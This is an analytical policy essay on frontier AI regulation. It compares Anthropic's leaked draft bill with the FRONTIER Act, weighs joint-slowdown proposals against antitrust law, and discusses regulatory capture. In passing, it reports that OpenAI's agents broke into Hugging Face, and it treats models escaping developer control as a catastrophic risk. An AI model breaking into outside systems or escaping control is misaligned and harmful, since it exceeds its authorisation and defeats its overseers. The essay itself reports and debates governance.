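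Both texts would have outside evaluators examine developers' models, put the Commerce Department in charge, and override some state laws. They differ mainly in how much power they give the government.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that can justify blocking a model | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | The same |
| Evaluators | Register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Need a licence to assess the largest developers |
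| Deadline for evaluators to report an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Commerce Department's power to set and update standards | None for evaluators or for what counts as safe | Yes, with a review of safety framework rules every year |
| How the government blocks a model | It must persuade a federal court first | The Secretary of Commerce issues an order, and courts review it later |
| State laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Overridden | Overridden |
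| State action to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Barred | Not expressly barred |

The draft is stronger in a few places. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), one of the most critical articles about the draft, praised its provisions on companies' security, on models that escape containment, and on the risks of using AI to automate AI research.

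### The harms that count

Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The FRONTIER Act's list is somewhat longer and includes chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

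Much of the press coverage focused on the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, which sound very high. They apply to the harm a model threatens to cause, so the government would not have to wait for anyone to die. As Anthropic pointed out, the thresholds came from California law. The FRONTIER Act has the same ones, so they cannot explain why critics preferred that bill.

The thresholds may still be too high. The FRONTIER Act, like California's law, counts only harm from a single incident. A model that helped criminals commit 1,000 separate frauds of $2 million each would do $2 billion of damage without qualifying. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, called the thresholds a compromise between worried people, who want them lower, and the industry, which wants them higher. He thought events had since strengthened the case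 for lowering them, and mentioned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer.

### Choosing and checking the evaluators

Anthropic's draft lets a developer pay its evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result. Illinois has the same rule, and so does the FRONTIER Act for its yearly compliance audits, so this was not a special favour to Anthropic. More unusually, the draft would let evaluators certify their own competence. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Suppose one evaluator charges $5 million and wants three months of access to a developer's systems, while another charges $1 million and asks only to read documents. If both reports satisfy the law, a developer under commercial pressure will be tempted to hire the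 second.

The FRONTIER Act requires two kinds of outside check. A developer is "large" if, over the past three years, it has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It needs a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, also needs a licensed evaluator to judge whether the framework is good enough. The evaluator must report at least every six months, and the government receives each report at the same time as the developer.

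To get a licence, an evaluator must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its methods that a new Under Secretary of Commerce finds adequate. It loses the licence if models it has verified turn out not to be safe enough, unless it had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. This gives the evaluator a reason to be strict, since a lenient report could end its business.

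The licensing scheme has weaknesses too. Developers still choose their evaluators. Licensed evaluators are immune from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct, so the threat of losing the licence has to be the main deterrent against bad evaluations. Evaluators must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and nobody can reliably measure either. Most seriously, the duty to hire a licensed evaluator begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that can take on the work. An official who disliked the law could delay the assessments indefinitely by licensing nobody. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not have to wait for the government's approval.

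The FRONTIER Act's size test also improves on California's. Officials would apply it every month to the previous three years, whereas California uses revenue from the last calendar year. A fast-growing developer would therefore face the heavier duties much sooner. But a developer must meet both conditions, so one that has spent billions without selling anything would still avoid those duties.

### Standards that officials can update

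The FRONTIER Act directs the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and to review them every year. California's law has no such minimum.

According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override state laws in this area, only Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said a bill overriding state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". Congress can be very slow to fix a safety law, as it was with the drug safety programmes that companies used to hinder generic copies.

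Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary may raise, but not lower, the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the Act covers. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, then two years from now a developer could match one of today's 10²⁶-operation models with a quarter of the computing, and the Act would not cover the new model. An official who noticed the danger would have to ask Congress to amend the Act.

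### Stopping a dangerous model

The two texts differ most sharply over emergencies. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluator, and it would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

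Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the department would already have had to show an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. But in a close case, the text would explicitly require the judge to weigh the drawbacks of acting but not those of waiting.

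Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model first:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary decision that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and issues a provisional order. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing inside the department, which must hold it and decide within 30 days. The Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order.
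3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, and can renew that order only by finding again that the risk exists.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in court, but the court may overturn it only if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

The order can cover a model that the developer uses only internally, as well as modified versions of the model. Ignoring the order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who deliberately ignores it can go to prison for up to ten years.

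This is a lot of power to give a political appointee. No court can review the provisional order during those 45 days, except on constitutional grounds. A developer that earned $20 billion a year from one model would lose about $2.5 billion if the Secretary suspended it for the full period, and the Act provides no compensation if the order was a mistake. A hostile administration could also threaten suspension to get something else from a company, without issuing an order.

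Anthropic's approach leaves the model available until the government proves its case. This resembles the rule the FCC eventually applied to AT&T's bans on outside equipment. But a dangerous AI model, unlike a faulty telephone, might do irreversible harm before the case is decided.

### Overriding state laws

Both texts would override state laws that require frontier developers to publish safety information, hire outside auditors or report incidents. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, although the FRONTIER Act's prohibition on "new substantive obligations" in these areas might seem to spare existing laws. Rep. Obernolte's office says a uniform national standard would prevent a patchwork of state regulations.

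The bill would permanently override state laws. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an earlier version that would have overridden them for only three years. An expiry date would have made Congress look at the results before extending the override. Without one, opponents of stricter rules only have to block new legislation to keep the override in place.

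States would keep some enforcement powers under the FRONTIER Act. Their attorneys general could receive developers' reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million for each day of a violation. Both texts also leave laws protecting children in place.

Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Calvin said this would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model. The FRONTIER Act's list of subjects that states may not regulate covers disclosure, auditing and incident reporting, but does not mention a direct ban on releasing dangerous models. A state might therefore still be able to pass a ban like the one in California's vetoed bill, though developers would surely argue in court that the Act prevents it.

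### Anthropic's defence

An Anthropic spokesperson initially defended the text, saying it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). A few days later Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, published a longer and more apologetic defence, which Mowshowitz quoted and answered point by point.

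Cimino said that federal policymakers had asked Anthropic to put the policies it had promoted for months into legislative language. The draft did not contain everything the company wanted, since some newer ideas, such as those in Amodei's essay on slowing AI development, were not yet ready to become law. Mowshowitz replied that a company that circulates a bill is telling legislators what it would accept. A weak text can become the starting point for negotiations and make stronger proposals look extreme.

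Cimino said Anthropic had argued since 2024 that Congress should override state laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He compared this to federal control of nuclear safety. He added that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation in some way. The draft preserved state whistleblower laws and companies' liability under ordinary state law, but Cimino conceded that its wording on overriding state laws was "not precise enough". He said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate developers' ability to shut down their models.

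This argument makes political sense, since a law with a concession may be better than no law. But the draft offered a large concession for a fairly weak standard. By October, a Republican and a Democrat had already sponsored a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, though that did not show such a bill could pass.

Cimino defended the role of the courts by comparing AI to dangerous workplaces and chemicals, where officials can seek an urgent court order. He agreed that the standard of proof must not be so high that the government never uses the power. Mowshowitz answered that under the workplace law a judge can issue a temporary order before the employer has heard about the case. He added that the evaluator the developer had chosen might be the government's only source of information inside the company, so if the evaluator was careless, officials might never learn that they should go to court.

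### Export controls and the fear of arbitrary action

Anthropic had a recent reason to distrust federal officials, who imposed export controls on its models in the summer of 2026. Hashim described the draft as self-protection by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. Mowshowitz wrote that the action over Fable 5, one of Anthropic's models, showed the government could already remove a model first and argue later. He thought it had done so in a terrible, improvised way that damaged relations with allies and trust in American technology. He proposed giving the government a formal power to suspend models and letting developers challenge suspensions quickly in court.

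The experience could explain why Anthropic wanted a judge to rule before the government could block a model. It could also explain why the company did not want officials to license evaluators or write standards, since a hostile administration might use either power against one developer. It does not explain why the draft restricted state legislatures and courts, which had not imposed the export controls.

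The draft may not have given Anthropic much protection from another such action. It barred other federal agencies from suspending a model, but Cimino said it left export controls and the government's national security powers in place. On this point, the FRONTIER Act, which Anthropic's critics preferred, seems to protect the company better than its own draft did. The Act makes its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer could sue over any other restriction imposed for that reason. The protection might not apply if the government gave a different reason, such as keeping technology away from a foreign rival.

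### The warning to investors

Anthropic warns in its share prospectus that the regulation it advocates could slow its growth relative to competitors. If the company expected the rules to burden it more than its competitors, it would have little reason to use them against those competitors.

American securities law gives some reason to believe the warning. A company that sells shares to the public is liable for important false statements and omissions in its registration documents, and buyers generally do not have to prove that it meant to deceive them. But they can recover only their losses. An investor who pays $100 for a share can sue for $20 if the price falls to $80 because the company hid a cost of regulation. If the company instead hid a benefit and the price rises to $120, the investor has no loss to recover.

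The law therefore encourages companies to describe every possible cost of a rule and gives them little reason to mention a possible advantage. The prospectus is reasonable evidence that Anthropic's lawyers thought regulation might be expensive, but almost no evidence about whether they also expected the company to gain from it. It also doesn't identify which rules they had in mind, which matters because an inexpensive audit by a self-certified evaluator would cost Anthropic much less than the FRONTIER Act's continuous assessment.

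The confidential draft is more useful evidence because Congress could have enacted its exact words. In 1902 Parke-Davis told officials privately that the regulations could not be too strict for it. By contrast, Anthropic's private text was more lenient than the company's public reputation suggested, although Anthropic may have softened it to win votes.

### How the bill favoured its author

In the December 2026 post defending Anthropic's record on California's bills, Amodei wrote that the draft's text on overriding state laws had gone too far and that he had not read it. He now wanted federal rules to set a minimum that states could exceed. That is a much larger change than the more precise wording Cimino had promised in October.

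An outsider can't check what Amodei read. The chief executive of a large company could plausibly leave a draft bill to its policy staff, but this one dealt with overriding state laws, the most controversial question in AI legislation that year. If his account is true, it suggests how a company that wants regulation can unintentionally produce a bill that favours itself. The staff who draft the bill are also responsible for protecting the company, and they will notice the risk of an unfair order against it sooner than the risk of an evaluator that is too lenient.

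The draft looks more like attempted capture than an attempt to shut out competitors. Self-certified evaluators would be cheap for every developer, and large rivals such as OpenAI and Google would have benefited as much as Anthropic from the hurdles to blocking a model. But several clauses would have moved power from the public's representatives to the developers as a group. The fear of arbitrary government action justifies some of that shift, though a quick court review after a suspension would have addressed much of that fear at less risk to the public.

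Criticism limited the damage, but only because someone leaked the text. Neither proposal has become law. Anthropic's remained a discussion draft that the company had promised to revise. LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed the FRONTIER Act in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with three Republican and two Democratic sponsors. The next version of Anthropic's bill will show whether the company's change of mind extends beyond state laws. Licensed evaluators would expose it to more outside control, as would standards that officials can tighten, and Amodei's preference for a federal floor does not by itself commit the company to either.

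## Proposals by AI companies to slow down together

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that the leading AI companies jointly slow the improvement of their models. A costly safety rule makes a product more expensive to make, but a joint slowdown limits what companies produce. Competition law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to such limits, because customers lose when companies hold back better products. Yet a company that slows down alone may only lose its place to a faster one.

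### A cartel and a safety agreement with the same payoffs

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to limit output, fix prices or divide up customers. Suppose two developers, A and B, dominate a market, and each can improve its models fast or slowly. The table shows their yearly profits in billions of dollars, with A's first.

| | B slows down | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 8, 8 | 2, 11 |
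| A goes fast | 11, 2 | 5, 5 |

As with the two developers who skipped extra testing, each company earns more by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and earn $5 billion each. With a binding agreement to slow down, each would earn $8 billion.

The table does not show where the extra $3 billion comes from. The companies may be saving on research while charging more for old models, or they may be avoiding accidents that would have driven away customers and led to lawsuits.

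The public benefits from an agreement to slow down only if the reduction in risk is worth more than the delay costs. Suppose the delay costs customers $10 billion a year in benefits from better models. If the agreement is purely a cartel, they get nothing in return. If it also lowers the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by two percentage points, that is worth $20 billion, and the public gains $10 billion overall. If it lowers the chance by only half a point, the benefit is $5 billion and the public loses $5 billion. Nobody can estimate the risk that precisely, so people who agree about the companies' incentives can still disagree about whether the public would benefit.

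Some features of an agreement are easier to check. It is more likely to be about safety if most of the harm it prevents would fall on people outside the companies. It should also leave out prices and market shares, since developers can postpone a risky kind of training without discussing subscription prices.

Both kinds of agreement need someone to verify compliance, because until someone notices, each company in the table gains $3 billion a year by cheating. If the companies check each other, they learn one another's plans, which makes a cartel easier to run. An outside body that reports to the government can also tell officials when a limit doesn't improve safety.

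The form of the limit determines whether newcomers can catch up. Suppose the leader's capability is 100 on some scale and a newcomer's is 40. A ceiling of 120 for everyone lets the newcomer catch up. A limit of 20% growth a year also lets the leader reach 120 in the first year, but it holds the newcomer to 48, so the leader stays two and a half times as capable.

### Amodei's two essays

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had advanced much faster since the summer because models were increasingly helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought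 a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers by studying them. He believed that an extra year or two of safety research could now greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to its work, as banks sometimes give their supervisors. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for the others. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of the second were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

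He also wrote that coordination would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". A company would want this whether it sincerely feared falling behind or hoped to protect its lead.

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

1. Risk assessment. Developers would assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or to use it internally, and disclose serious incidents publicly.
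2. Testing and auditing. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test the models.
3. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer would have to admit them and let them judge whether its precautions are adequate.
4. A speed limit on self-improvement. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could lengthen the wait.
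5. Pacing the frontier. Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block both internal use and public release through a defined administrative process. Anthropic's draft bill of October would have let evaluators certify themselves and required officials to go to court first, so Amodei was now accepting much more outside control. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he also opposed letting companies use compliance with AI laws to protect themselves from ordinary lawsuits.

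This version of the plan would largely avoid the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other. It might also let newcomers catch up. Anthropic's trial of the speed limit, a 14-day wait, applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law did the same, a developer further behind could use its newest model for research immediately.

Anthropic also slowed down on its own. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. Anthropic did this mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and no security incident had forced the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since American frontier developers are rarely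 more than a few months apart.

A company that slows down before its rivals agree to do so risks the worst result in the table, so the delay is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. It would be stronger evidence if outsiders could tell what the company gave up by delaying. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic has made short-term sacrifices for safety in some cases but not others, and that circumstances have sometimes left it little choice, in ways that are not obvious.

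Amodei also tries to change competitors' behaviour through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This spreads precautions through competition for staff, without requiring an agreement between companies. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has to race towards more powerful AI to have this influence, which encourages others to race too, and that the precautions at the "top" are still badly inadequate.

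### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI called for international standards in September. On 30 November, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) also reported that they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

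Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text:

*Perplexity = 1 ÷ average probability the model gave to each word that actually came next*

The average here is a geometric mean. If a model gave the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another, the average is the square root of 1/16, or 1/4, and the perplexity is 4, the same as if the model had chosen among four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity.

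A published numerical limit has some advantages over a private understanding. Outsiders could check it if they had access to the models and a secret sample of text, and developers could compare results without revealing prices or product plans. A newcomer could catch up until it reached the same limit as everyone else. But if the leading developers decided which safeguards were adequate, they could control when a newcomer was allowed to exceed the limit.

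Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. This can make the model far better at writing software or breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan expected a perplexity limit to push developers towards more reinforcement learning. He also thought developers could easily game the measure, for example by training a model to predict the test text slightly worse while keeping its useful skills.

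If Kaplan is right, a perplexity limit could slow one kind of research without reducing the danger. As a competitor, his company also has an interest in which measure the industry adopts, since any measure will constrain some developers more than others. But his objections are technical, and independent researchers can test them.

### The antitrust exemption before Congress

American courts generally treat a bare agreement between competitors to limit output as illegal, whatever its motive. They judge many other kinds of cooperation by the "rule of reason", under which they weigh the harms to competition against the benefits to competition. Safety does not fit easily into that comparison. In 1978 an engineering society defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court rejected the defence because the society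 was assuming that competition itself was harmful.

Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, want to create an exemption for AI. Their Senate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would let companies share information and assistance about serious AI security risks, and agree to delay or limit the training, testing, use or release of AI. The risks include loss of human control, damage to critical infrastructure, help with weapons of mass destruction, and theft by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

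Reducing these risks would have to be the companies' "exclusive purpose", and at most an insubstantial part of the activity could serve any other purpose. If someone sued, the companies would have to prove this. Before starting a joint delay, they would also have to notify the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division in writing, but they would not need approval. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

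The sponsors first offered the exemption as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which the Congressional Record (2026) printed on 13 July. The separate bill that they introduced ten days later differs in ways that matter for competition:

| | Amendment of 13 July | Bill of 23 July |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do to arrange a delay | Share information and assistance to coordinate it | Coordinate or make agreements |
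| What lets the Attorney General overcome the exemption | Deciding that the companies lack good faith or are otherwise unreasonably anticompetitive | The companies fail to prove their purpose, or the Attorney General shows that the delay would probably increase security risks overall |
| Where the clause against price-fixing, dividing markets and boycotts applies | Information-sharing only | Information-sharing only |

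Under the later text, the government could not stop a delay merely because it unreasonably hurt competition, if the companies had proved their purpose. The clause against price-fixing and boycotts also does not mention agreements to delay, though openly fixing prices would almost certainly fail the "exclusive purpose" test anyway. A boycott is harder to rule out, because if several developers agreed to deny computing power to a company that refused to slow down, they could argue that this served only to reduce the risk.

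The bill would also keep the notices secret. Suppose three developers tell the Justice Department that they will hold back certain models for six months. Their customers and smaller rivals would have no right to see the notice, so they might not know there was anything to challenge. Secrecy makes sense for a weakness that a foreign spy could exploit, but the government could publish the length of a delay and the companies involved without describing the weakness.

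The sponsors emphasised a different problem, distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of someone else's (Senator Adam Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, 2026). Google and several AI safety groups endorsed the bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list of endorsers. In June, Representative Bob Latta had already proposed an exemption for joint delays (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*), so Congress did not get the idea from Amodei's essays. Senators had at one point secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026).

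Supporters say current antitrust law discourages useful cooperation. An article in Just Security argues that competition leaves companies less time to build in safeguards and that a firm legal basis for collaboration would help. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than this debate suggests. In *4 Paths to AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, he points to existing legal routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

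Most antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption. Many wanted official guidance, such as a Justice Department letter telling companies how it views a specific plan. Guidance is easier to withdraw than a law. One expert doubted that today's agencies would handle the task well, and another wanted an exemption or guidance for any explicit coordination.

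### The White House Accord

The Trump administration promoted voluntary commitments instead. On 29 September the president and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Amodei wrote that the accord encouraged companies across the industry to take steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators.

On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The president's AI task force set the timetable, but the commitments are ones the companies were willing to sign. Congress did not vote on them, and a company that misses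 a deadline would not violate a statute.

The duties due by January do not limit what anyone may build, so they do not resemble a cartel, and their cost is trivial for companies of this size. The main danger is that they will accomplish little, because a company can hire an undemanding auditor, and that politicians will then treat them as a reason not to pass a law. The standards due in January will be more informative than the deadlines, especially if they specify what an auditor must examine and who sees the result.

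### The charge that this is a cartel

The conservative commentator Erick Erickson and Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the smaller AI developer Cohere, have called the companies' plans a cartel. The Trump administration has described the request for an exemption as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse.

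There are substantial grounds for the charge. The companies proposing to slow down are already ahead, and a joint delay would let them spend less on research and computing while they kept selling their existing models, without fear of being overtaken by one another. They also know the most about the danger that is supposed to justify the delay, so outsiders would struggle to tell when the delay had lasted long enough. One of the Chamber's experts warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as AT&T did with its ban on outside equipment.

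*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 21 September 2026) reports on a suit that accuses the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, which could harm paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove that an agreement existed. American law does not forbid a company from publicly urging a slowdown, or several companies from independently deciding that one is wise, though a court may treat their public statements as evidence of an agreement.

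Gomez's complaint deserves attention because Cohere is the kind of company that a cartel might shut out. But a smaller competitor usually gains when the leaders slow down, because it can win their customers and catch up. Cohere would lose mainly if the slowdown also applied to it, or if it had to meet the leaders' standards to do business. His complaint is therefore stronger against a limit that the leaders design for everyone than against a delay that only the leaders observe.

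Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has questioned the companies' sincerity because they are asking for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary of AI's Dual Push for Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are compatible. In the payoff table, each company gets the same $8 billion whether a law or a private agreement makes both slow down, and a company that expects Congress to take years might want the agreement in the meantime. But under a law, officials set the limits and can change them against the companies' wishes. If a company kept pressing for an exemption after Congress had passed an adequate law, that would be much stronger evidence for Ferguson's suspicion.

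The companies can answer that they have asked for outside supervision, which a cartel would normally avoid. Amodei wants evaluators inside his company and a government with the power to block the company's models. He has also left room for states to pass stricter laws. None of his five principles would fix prices or divide customers. This answer is convincing for the legislation he describes but weaker for the Schiff–Banks bill, which would let companies design their own delay and notify one official in secret.

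The journalist Timothy Noah objects that the companies should not write the solution at all. Anthropic's draft bill suggested how even a sincere company can write rules that suit itself. One of the Chamber's experts similarly argued that the major developers had shown they lack the incentive to protect the public, and that governments should regulate AI in advance. Excluding the companies is difficult in practice because few people outside them know how frontier training works, but legislators can take their technical advice without letting them choose the limits or decide who checks them.

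### The charge that the plans are too weak

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, is worried that the companies would slow down too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports Amodei's first three principles and likes the idea of a waiting period, but estimates that it would buy little time:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
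|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as in Anthropic's trial | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are median results from a model with very uncertain inputs. The figures for the longer wait also rest on the generous assumptions that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

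Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown among American companies could not last long enough without an international agreement. The project would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to keep racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead.

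Lifland also disagrees with Amodei about how to set the limit. Amodei would make progress depend on whether safety has kept up with capability. The project prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, because experts can't yet assess risk well enough to avoid disputes over each model. A cap is easier to verify and leaves companies less room to argue their way past the limit. But its effect on competition would depend on how it is set. The same cap for every company would let smaller developers grow up to it, while a percentage cut from each company's current use would preserve the leaders' advantage.

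Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and he does not want to give up its benefits, such as new medical treatments. He also believes that developers can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. His disagreement with Lifland is mostly about how long the safety research will take. If a year or two is enough, American developers might be able to slow down together under government supervision. If it takes a decade, an antitrust exemption will not help much, because it cannot bind a developer in China.

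## How to tell a useful rule from a protective one

You can't tell who caused a rule, or whether the public lost by it, just from which companies gained. Almost any rule leaves some companies better off than others, and companies have gained both from rules they asked for, such as the vaccine law of 1902, and from rules they fought, such as the drug law of 1962. Yet many accusations of regulatory capture show only that some company gained.

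### What counts as proof of capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. Someone who claims that an industry has captured a rule should:

1. Say what the public interest requires, precisely enough that others could show the account to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry intended this and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

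Scholars have often accepted much weaker evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while supervising very little, and to adopt the railroads' point of view as it aged. Writers have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. As Carpenter and Moss point out, it proves only that one observer with a stake in the matter expected this.

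Closer study sometimes finds little or no evidence that a rule was made to protect established firms. In 1927 federal regulators refused to open more of the radio spectrum to broadcasting, and later writers blamed established stations that wanted to keep competitors off the air. Moss and Carpenter, in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of the same book, describe research by Moss and Jonathan Decker that found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

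A standard that requires proof of intention will miss some real cases of capture, because companies seldom write their intentions down. Carpenter and Moss accept this because they think false accusations are now the more common mistake. Their standard also doesn't specify how much influence counts as capture. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* notes that scholars have no accepted unit for measuring it, so nobody can say whether one slightly weakened rule or one missed inspection would count.

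Capture also varies in how much damage it does. Under weak capture, the industry has made a rule worse, but the public is still better off than it would be with no rule. Under strong capture, the public would do better to scrap the rule or replace it completely. In its simplest form, the test for strong capture is:

*Benefits of the rule − its costs − loss caused by capture < 0*

Suppose a rule would prevent $10 billion of harm a year at a cost of $4 billion. If industry pressure removes $2 billion of the benefit, the public still gains $4 billion a year, and the capture is weak. If it removes $7 billion, the public loses $1 billion a year, and the capture is strong. A smaller distortion can make a marginal rule harmful. The same $2 billion loss would be strong capture of a rule whose net benefit was only $1 billion.

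The distinction matters because many people who detect capture recommend deregulation, which makes sense only if the capture is strong. Moss and Carpenter suspect strong capture is rare, although the agencies in their book are mostly American. They also think companies now try to weaken or avoid rules, which they call corrosive capture, more often than they try to build barriers against competitors.

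Basel II comes closer to meeting the full standard than most of the cases here, because critics can compare the fall in capital with the Basel Committee's published aims. The evidence is weakest on causation, since regulators had their own reasons to want finer measures of risk.

The evidence of causation is better for California's SB 53, because a legislative committee listed the changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. But nobody has shown how much the audits that legislators removed would have improved public safety. If this was capture, it was probably weak, because a law that requires safety plans is very likely better than no law. Anthropic wrote down what it wanted in a draft federal bill, but Congress has not enacted it, so it has not changed policy anywhere.

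### What studies of AI policy have measured

Researchers have documented a lot of industry influence on AI policy. They have much less evidence of intention and almost none of harm.

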